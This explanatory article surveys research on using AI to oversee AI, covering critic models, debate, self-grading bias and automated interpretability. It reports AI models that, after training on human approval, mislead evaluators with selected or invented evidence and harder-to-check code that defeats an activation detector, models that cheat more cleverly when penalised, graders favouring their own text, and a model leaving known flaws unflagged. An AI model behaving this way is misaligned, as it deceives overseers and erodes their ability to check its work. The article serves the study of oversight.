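# Whether more capable AI can find its own weaknesses and improve oversight

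## What is claimed for more capable AI in oversight, and what is feared?

Oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to learn how an AI system behaves and to correct it when it behaves badly. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can now also write software and operate computers. People used to do nearly all oversight themselves. They read a model's answers, rated them, tried to provoke failures and decided whether the model was fit for release. Developers now hand parts of this work to other AI models. This is attractive because more capable models are better at finding faults, but the same progress makes the next model's faults harder to find.

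Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers or users want. It concerns motives more than ability or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) points out that an aligned system may be too stupid to succeed, and that one that runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves badly. Interpretability is the study of what the computations inside a neural network represent and do. A monitor is a model that reads another model's actions, or its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before or between its actions), and flags misbehaviour. Assurance is evidence and argument good enough to justify relying on a system, which requires more than the observations these activities produce. Whether anyone may rely on a model that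 has passed every test so far depends on what the tests could have caught.

### The shortage of human judgement

According to Transformer, roughly 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. By 2025 there were about six times as many, still a small fraction of the field. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that if AI labour speeds up the building of stronger systems while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow, they would probably run out of time.

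The standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), an early model trained this way, InstructGPT, took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or some ten people working for a year. Any large company can pay for that much feedback, but it is harder to find raters who can recognise a good answer, as the method assumes they can. OpenAI expected this assumption to fail on tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and warned that models might then learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. A 2023 TIME profile of the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives a more everyday example. A chief executive who asked GPT-4 how to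 maximise profits could probably tell if its advice would bankrupt her, but the advice of later systems may be too complex for her to judge.

### The hopeful argument

Suppose, then, that the people doing the judging get help from models. The case for expecting this to work runs as follows.

1. Checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it.
2. Skill at checking rises with general capability, so better models make better checkers.
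3. AI labour is cheap, and a developer can multiply it: one competent reviewer can become thousands of copies.
4. So each generation of models can help people oversee the next.

The overseer is the system or person doing the checking, and the target is the system being checked. The capability gap is the difference in ability between them, and scalable oversight usually means methods that would let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger target. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a model helps a person judge a summary of a book they have not read, which would otherwise take a long time. The model summarises the chapters, and the person reads those summaries before judging the summary of the whole book. That judgement is used to train the model, the improved model becomes a better assistant, and the assisted person moves on to a harder task. OpenAI calls this recursive reward modelling.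 The assistant need not be more capable than the target. If checking is easier than producing, a person with an assistant as capable as the target still has the advantage, so much of the argument depends on that premise.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said he wanted models to take over 99 or 99.9 per cent of research tasks, increasing output ten, a hundred or a thousand times. If machines do a share *f* of the work in negligible time and people still do the remaining 1 − *f*, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*), which is tenfold at 90 per cent, a hundredfold at 99 and a thousandfold at 99.9. The gain is therefore limited by the work left to people, which on this plan is largely checking.

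### How the aim changed

Under the 2022 plan, which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, OpenAI would train models with human feedback, then train models to assist human evaluation, and then train models to do alignment research. Its human researchers would move from producing that research to reviewing it. The plan depended on the claim that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". The three also warned that assistance with evaluation could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, and that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use if it was poorly aligned.

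A year later OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, started from the claim that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it in great numbers. OpenAI set aside a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and gave itself four years. Models would help evaluate other models and would search automatically for problematic behaviour and internals. The researchers would also test their own oversight by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether their methods caught them.

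The OpenAI team no longer exists, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, a rival developer. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) no longer thinks human researchers must align a superintelligence themselves. They need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He had argued since 2022 for a modest first system of this kind, but requiring it to be more trustworthy than its makers sets a higher standard. He is confident in the approach because human researchers could still understand a human-level model's work in their own field. He also notes that Anthropic's model, Claude, already writes nearly all of his team's research code and reads most of the transcripts.

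Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Taken at face value, this implies that the tools raise each remaining person's output by 11 to 33 per cent. That is a real gain, though far short of tenfold, and the tools have since been surpassed. More importantly, Leike concedes in the same essay that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce, and that a good part of a year's effort brought little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success.

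### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking an answer is sometimes clearly easier than finding it. Confirming that 8,051 equals 83 times 97 takes one multiplication, while finding a factor by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. For a six-hundred-digit number, a computer can multiply the two factors in an instant, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find them in any useful time. The multiplication settles the question no matter who supplied the factors, even a liar.

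A two-hundred-page report concluding that a new model is safe to release is hard to check. A reviewer can redo the statistics and rerun some of the experiments, but the conclusion is about what the model will *not* do in situations nobody has listed. The reviewer must also judge whether the tests resembled real use, whether the model recognised them as tests, whether anyone left out an awkward result, and whether a dozen sound experiments together support the conclusion. A single genuine counterexample would refute the report, and a reviewer could confirm it quickly, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Checking a reported fault is therefore much easier than checking the claim that no faults remain, and a decision to release a model depends on the second.

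Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, makes the fullest case that research is relatively easy to evaluate. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and its reviews take about 12 hours in all. Yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94 per cent for the most highly rated papers. The 77 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly on rejections. Reviewers may also agree because they share a blind spot, so agreement doesn't show that their decisions are correct. If review at this depth were enough, and AI did the rest of the work, people would spend only 1.2 per cent as much time on each paper and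 output could grow about eightyfold. But such a brief review would be a weak safeguard for a decision about a powerful model.

Leike lists exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Writing one's signature is easier than authenticating it, and anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog so that nobody else can recognise it. His more worrying cases involve an adversary. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would approve the code. When running code before approving it is too risky, he allows that rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

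The post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Optimists' appeal to NP, a class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly even where finding them seems to take very long, is nearly circular because problems only belong to NP if checking is quick. The post's counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

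A good reply to this is that a reviewer can reject work that people cannot check, though this succeeds only where adequate evidence exists in a form that people can follow. If nobody can tell whether a program halts, the reviewer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does, or for a proof. Leike applies this reasoning to a model that writes code based on an unexplained hunch that some number is prime. The assistant points out that evidence is missing, and people throw the code away even if the hunch was right, so some good work is lost. People can follow a proof that a number is prime, but nobody has yet said what a proof of a new model's safety would look like.

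When people cannot tell from a piece of work whether it is right, they rely on what they know about its author. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. In his example, a reader's confidence in a string theory textbook may rest partly on knowing who wrote it and how. Colleagues usually have good reason to think a human researcher is trying to get things right. They have less reason to think this of an AI system, so they must rely more on evaluating its output. Human researchers may convince one another partly because they know something about one another, which weakens Leike's argument that they could not do so if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce. Carlsmith remains hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can test, but is more doubtful about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about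 it.

Abundant AI labour makes the problem worse. An early objector in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. For illustration, if models produce 1,000 proposals, of which ten are sound, and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the rest, they will pass about 9 sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, even though no model is trying to deceive them. With ten times as many proposals of the same quality, they would pass ten times as many of both.

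### The target improves too

Even if better models make better checkers, the models they check will also be better. If a year's progress makes a target's faults harder to notice by as much as it improves an overseer's ability to notice them, the capability gap stays the same. The new overseer would do very well against last year's model, but no better against this year's model than the old overseer did against last year's. Rising scores for AI critics or monitors therefore cannot resolve this worry unless the targets in the test also improved.

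Even real improvement may be too little. The essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The same error rate does more harm when a model manages a company's servers than when it drafts emails. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, says he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. He adds that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so the penalty makes the cheating harder to detect.

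Leike argued in 2022 that automation would let a company get more safety research done by using more computing power. A developer whose safety methods had fallen behind could then move chips from capabilities research to safety research. Whether it would do so with competitors close behind depends on the company, not on any property of the models.

### Help that nobody can yet vouch for

Another fear is that AI systems may produce large amounts of safety research before anyone can tell whether it is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could lead to compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no AI system attempts sabotage. They argue that errors would go undetected because alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They add that even correct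 results could be combined into an overconfident overall assessment.

Small versions of the problem are already familiar. Transformer describes users of Claude Opus 4.5 who found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified immediately when asked about them directly. The model was able to identify the problems, but the users learned that its help had been incomplete only because they had noticed the problems themselves.

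Testing a safety method that AI systems have devised may not spare people the work of assurance. *Automation collapse* contrasts two arrangements. In the first, people design the method and AI systems fill in details, such as descriptions of what each neuron in a network does, and people have grounds for confidence that no bad detail can spoil the whole. In the second, AI systems do the research and devise the method. If people then validate it by experiment, they have been spared inventing it, but they still have to do assurance work similar to what a method of their own would have required.

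This fear would remain even if overseers got ahead of the systems they oversee. A slower schedule or a larger budget might let overseers catch up, but people would still need cases with independently known answers to check whether an overseer's verdicts were right.

### Four claims that are easily run together

When people say that AI can find its own weaknesses, they may have any of four abilities in mind:

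- A model finds faults in answers, whether its own or another model's.
- A model reports accurately on its own internal states.
- A model examines other models and discovers how they misbehave.
- A model improves the methods that people use for oversight.

Evidence that a model has one of these abilities is not evidence that it has the others. A critic that spots a bug is reading the text in front of it, which doesn't show that it has access to its own computations. To test a model's report on itself, researchers need independent evidence about the internal state it describes, since a model with no such access could still produce a fluent and plausible report. Examining another model requires inventing a situation in which it will misbehave, and neither spotting errors nor self-knowledge supplies that skill. An excellent examiner may also be applying methods that people devised, without being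 able to devise better ones.

The claim about improving methods covers several kinds of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, making particular systems more aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Agents can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), automated researchers reduced faults for which public benchmarks already existed. Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work and observes that it is often the hardest part of an experiment.

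## Do more capable models find more faults in answers, their own included?

A critique is a person's or model's statement of what is wrong with an answer. On most tests, stronger language models write better critiques. But most of these tests give every critic the same answers, so they don't show whether stronger models can still find the faults when the answers improve too.

### Critiques of summaries

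*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at OpenAI in which language models learned to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Paid reviewers wrote the first summaries, and a model learned to imitate them. The reviewers then criticised the model's summaries, and a new model learned both tasks from the enlarged collection. The team repeated this cycle several times, which let the models improve at both tasks together. Because one model learned both tasks, it had the same knowledge when criticising summaries as when writing them.

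The team then asked reviewers to find as many faults as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model. The assisted reviewers found about 50 per cent more faults. When the model had written the summaries, unassisted reviewers criticised 54 per cent of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted reviewers criticised 78 per cent and gave an average rating of 4.9.

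To check whether assisted reviewers were listing more faults only because they accepted bad suggestions, the team had people write summaries with a hidden flaw and record it. Assisted reviewers found the recorded flaw 45 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for those working alone. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71 per cent of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73 per cent of the unassisted reviewers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. However, most of the extra faults were minor, and the model's critiques were much less helpful than those written by people.

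Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different ability, each criticising its own summaries. Reviewers found nothing to criticise in more than 30 per cent of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15 per cent of the worst models'. Yet the stronger models also produced a helpful critique for a larger share of their own flawed summaries. Skill at criticism was therefore growing faster than skill at writing summaries that are hard to criticise, as the hopeful argument requires.

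The team pointed out limits to this result. The training data contained more critiques of the stronger models' work, though the team thought this made little difference. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical ordering. The models had learned only by imitation, and nobody knew whether the trend would hold after reinforcement learning. Summaries are also easy to check, since a person needs about ten minutes.

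### Detecting a fault without stating it

A model can give a yes-or-no verdict on an answer as well as a critique of it, and the two may not agree. Saunders and colleagues compared them by letting each choose between two answers that the model had written to the same question. They measured three quantities:

- G, the average quality of a single answer.
- D, the average quality of the answer that the model's own verdict favours.
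- C, the average quality of the answer that looks better once a person has read the model's critique of each and judged how serious the faults are.

D − G measures how well the model can recognise its better work, and C − G measures how much of that ability reaches a person through critiques. If D is greater than C, the model's judgments depend on something its critiques leave out.

On summaries, D exceeded C by about the same amount for weak and strong models. On some artificial tasks the difference was negative, so it depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interpreted the result on summaries to mean that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The paper also suggests that part of the difference may arise because a model recognises the writing style of a careless reviewer and marks the summary down without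 having found any particular fault. In that case, the model has no unstated critique to give. Under either explanation, the person is warned that a summary may be flawed but isn't told what is wrong with it.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained with human feedback. Raters often cannot tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is correct, so the team made sure they knew of at least one real bug. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and recorded the change. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these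 rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that that model scored highly.

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80 per cent of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues claim only that they were typical of the people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, not that they were the best reviewers available. The published accounts disagree about naturally occurring bugs. The paper's abstract says raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

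Larger models missed fewer bugs, but training models specifically to find bugs also made a large difference. The team roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match a specially trained critic. A developer that relies only on general progress will therefore have considerably weaker critics than it could have trained.

CriticGPT also found faults outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and checked the answer, and gave it a substantially lower rating in 24 per cent of these cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave substantially lower ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look better than it should, because the 24 per cent covers only the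 answers it had picked out, and because its critique may have swayed the second reviewer.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include one that doesn't exist. The models that caught more bugs also invented problems more often. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this tradeoff by generating many candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of *r* + *λn*, where *r* is the predicted human rating, *n* is the number of passages flagged in the critique, and *λ* is a weight they chose. A larger *λ* gives a more thorough critique with more false complaints.

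At the standard setting, CriticGPT commented on about four passages per answer. Suppose that ten out of 100 programs each contain one serious bug, and the critic catches eight of them. A reviewer then has about 400 comments to read, eight of which describe a serious bug. A tired reviewer may skim and miss some of those eight.

Contractors who started with CriticGPT's critiques improved them, often deleting comments and seldom adding any. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. According to OpenAI, raters preferred the edited critiques to those written by unassisted people more than 60 per cent of the time.

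McAleese and colleagues wanted critic models to help produce better training data and so better models, but they did not test whether this worked, because the experiment would have cost too much. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. They also tested only short programs and did not cover bugs spread over many lines.

### Finding the actual error

A reviewer who rejects a flawed argument for the wrong reason is right by luck and may misjudge the next one. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the verdict and the reason separately. They collected worked solutions to problems in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban, with notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Eight models released in 2024 and 2025 judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the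 error. Another model decided whether that error matched the one in the notes.

The table gives the best score any model reached on some of this material. The score for verdicts, called F1, is 1 for a perfect reviewer. It combines how many of the solutions the model passes are correct with how many of the correct solutions it passes.

| Material | Best model's verdicts (F1) | Errors the best model named | Errors named in the comparison |
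|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Solutions to graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, given the correct solution) |
| Solutions to problems that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, given the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Arguments with the right conclusion about a program but the wrong reasons | not scored | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

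Weaker models were worse at naming errors than one would expect from their verdicts. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave about as good verdicts as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but it named the error much less often. The ranking also changed with the subject. OpenAI's o3 was the best critic overall, while the Claude models did well on law, where o3-mini did badly.

On the science questions, o3 had the best score, and it named more errors when Recchia and colleagues also gave it the correct solution. Nobody can give a critic this advantage on questions that humans can't answer.

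The last row of the table matters most for safety reviews. A report may correctly conclude that a model is safe enough to release but rest on a faulty argument, and the same argument could later support a false conclusion. The best critic found the fault in only two in five such arguments. The human experts did worse and often disagreed, so some of these arguments may have no single error that every competent reader would identify.

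These scores probably understate what current models can do. The collection can also measure little further progress, because the best models already matched or beat the human experts on most of it.

### Help from a weaker critic

The strongest model has no stronger model to criticise it, so it matters whether a weaker one can do so usefully. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The stronger model answers a question, the weaker one criticises the answer, and the stronger one revises it. The critic doesn't need to know the right answer and might only suggest that a condition is missing or that an extreme case needs checking.

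On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the stronger of two models solved 43 at the first attempt and the weaker one solved 24. With the weaker model's critique, the stronger one solved 45. A different pair of models improved from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions, and from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on a test of following exact instructions.

The gain on science looks larger if the model makes 16 attempts and any correct one counts, as the score then rises from 83.8 to 90.4 per cent. But this gain is useful only if somebody can pick out the correct answer afterwards, which is the hard part of oversight.

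Jin and colleagues next varied the quality of the critique, using one critique per question for all 16 attempts. The score on the science questions was 92.4 per cent when they chose a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 87.4 per cent when they chose one at random. When they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the score was 83.3 per cent, slightly below the score with no critique.

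On the instruction-following test, by contrast, the model scored 88.0 per cent even with the worst critiques, compared with 77.8 per cent without any. Perhaps few of the critiques did harm, or a second attempt helps whatever the critique contains. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the stronger model never revised its answers without a critique.

In a further experiment, the team trained strong models to answer as they would after a good critique, but without receiving one. Average scores on instruction-following rose from 61.6 to a peak of 68.7 per cent. Scores on science rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent, then fell to 39.3 by the end of training. The team counted critiques as good if they had led to a correct revised answer, which required knowing the correct answers. The method is meant for tasks on which weak supervisors cannot provide reliable labels, and the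 experiment doesn't show that it works there.

### Checking one's own work

Saunders and colleagues asked why a model should be able to find flaws in its own answers, since a model that understood them could perhaps have avoided them. They answered that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. This is more plausible for some mistakes than for others. A second look may catch a dropped digit in a sum the model usually gets right, but if the model has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe to take together, it will rely on the same false information when it checks its advice. Another model might catch that error, though different models often share mistakes.

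The evidence on self-correction fits this distinction. In the 2022 experiments by Saunders and colleagues, large models improved their summaries by revising them in response to their own critiques, while small models did not. But revising with critiques beat revising without them only when the model wrote several critiques and chose the best. After accounting for the extra computing power this used, revising an answer several times without critiques and keeping the best version seemed to work better.

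McAleese and colleagues reviewed later work and concluded that self-correction had succeeded more clearly when the model received extra information than when it had only its own answer to go on. One way to get such information is to run a program and read the error message. They cited a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet*. Developers can also train a model to revise its work, but according to Jin and colleagues, these methods need either a way to verify answers or a critic at least as strong as the model that wrote them.

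Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that language models often failed to refute subtly incorrect programs, even for problems the models could solve from scratch. Checking a solution was sometimes harder for those models than producing one, though the hopeful argument assumes that checking is easier.

A model may also favour its own work. Developers often use language models to grade model answers, which may include the grader's own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery and colleagues, defines self-preference as rating one's own text above text by others that human annotators consider equally good. The leading models in the study showed self-preference, and all three identified their own writing more than half the time with no special training. When the researchers trained models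 to recognise their own text better or worse, self-preference rose or fell roughly in proportion. This suggests that the models favour the text partly because it is theirs. Because training can change other things too, the researchers also trained models on other properties of text that might have explained the link.

Later papers question how much of the reported preference is bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker rival is right to always prefer its own answers. Some researchers had used a third model to judge quality, but they still had not separated deserved preference from harmful preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that earlier tests used few models, or drew the graders and the competitors from the same group, which gave each grader a different set of rivals and made the graders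 hard to compare.

Suppose a model's answers are better than a rival's in 70 of 100 pairs, and the model prefers its own in 80. Between 10 and 30 of those 80 choices are mistaken, but researchers can't tell how many from the 80 per cent rate alone. To measure the model's bias towards its own answers, they need cases in which they know independently that its answer is worse.

### Do people judge better with help?

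Critiques help oversight only if the people who read them make better decisions. The reviewers in OpenAI's experiments were told to look for faults, but in ordinary use a person doesn't know whether there is a fault and usually believes the model is competent.

Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in their work on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four.

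Conversation with the model raised participants' scores from 55 per cent, little better than guessing, to 71 per cent. They would have scored 75 per cent if they had accepted the model's direct answer every time.

Half of the participants first read the model's argument for each of the two options. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

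The second study gave people more time and better tools. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

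Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even though later participants were paid 15 dollars for each correct answer. Confirmation bias is a natural explanation, since a person who confirms one of the model's claims may trust the rest. But a question that misled GPT-4 may also mislead somebody searching the web, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. Ten more people answered the questions with no AI help and averaged 73 per cent. The top two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers.

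Bowman and colleagues had a more hopeful result in 2022, when people who could talk to a model outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The team suspects that people did well by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, an advantage that disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

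Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) wider review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, fits that explanation. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect either way. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone.

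### Debate between models

When a single model argues for a wrong answer, no opponent challenges it. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The method depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood when a capable opponent attacks both.

Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges were more accurate after debates. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. According to *FindTheFlaws*, more persuasive debaters made the same judge more accurate.

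But consultancy is a weak baseline for debate when the consultant is assigned a side, because it then argues for the wrong answer half the time. A good model that chooses its own answer is wrong much less often. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a consultant that chose its own side, using weak language models as judges, and found no consistent advantage for debate overall. Judges did better with debate when the consultant chose the wrong answer and worse when it chose the right one.

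These effects can easily cancel. If a model is right three times in four, its average accuracy in judging its answers stays the same when it gains 15 points on the wrong ones and loses 5 points on the right ones. An overseer who mainly fears rare, serious errors might still accept that exchange, since rejecting a good answer often means only repeating some work.

Newer experiments have not settled the question. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates and found that the best of the simpler alternatives to debate was to show the judge a separate argument for each side. Some of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that more capable judges did better but more capable debaters made no difference, contrary to the earlier finding that stronger debaters help. Question difficulty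 stayed the same throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

In their 2025 paper, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with any such method than by listening to a modern frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen.

### Answers that learn to convince

GPT-4's mistakes in the studies of confirmation bias were ordinary, but training on human approval can produce mistakes that are harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers did not instruct or deliberately train any model to deceive.

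In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the passage task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model on, so it rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

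For the reading task, the judges were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, who had three minutes for each answer. For programming, they were ten students who could program, who had ten minutes. Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points on programming, but it hardly made the answers more correct.

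With the reward based on judgements of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. With the general reward, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, and on programming it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

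The trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

Both models in the study were small by current standards, and the judges had little time. Judges with a day for each program would probably accept fewer bad ones. But people are short of time wherever they want AI to help check work, and the models learned to exploit the shortcuts people take when they hurry.

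Critic models are under the same pressure to persuade raters as the models that write answers. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human ratings, and a critic can raise its ratings by finding real faults or by making doubtful ones sound convincing. Raters could check each critique against the bugs that had been inserted. Without a planted fault, a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one, as Saunders and colleagues warned.

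## Can AI make a model's inner workings readable, and can a model report its own?

A critic sees only what a model has written, and a model can learn to write answers that fool a reader, so some researchers study the computation that produced the answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into long lists of numbers called activations. It transforms these lists layer by layer and then chooses the next token. If a model has worked out the right answer but is about to give a wrong one, its activations should contain some trace of this.

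Nobody can directly read the numbers inside a model, so researchers either train another model to translate them or ask the model itself what it is doing. Either method can produce a fluent but false account, so the reliability of the experiments below depends on how researchers checked the answers.

### Explaining neurons one at a time

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It produces one number for each token, and a large number means that it responds strongly. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out the three steps:

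1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activity on them, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 uses the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token.
3. **Compare.** The description gets a high score if the predicted activity closely matches the real activity.

Suppose a neuron's activity on the words "the red car stopped" is 0, 8, 1 and 0. Given the description "colour words", the simulator might predict 0, 9, 0 and 0, which is close. Given "vehicles", it might predict 0, 0, 9 and 0, and that description would score badly even if it sounded sensible.

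OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* found that more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. But the technique worked poorly on larger target models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

Most of the scores were also low. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, so no short description would fit them.

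And a high score shows only that a description fits the neuron's activity on the text the researchers tried. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put GPT-4's explanations through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron responds to every text that mentions the concept in its explanation and to no others. The second checked whether interfering with the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect.

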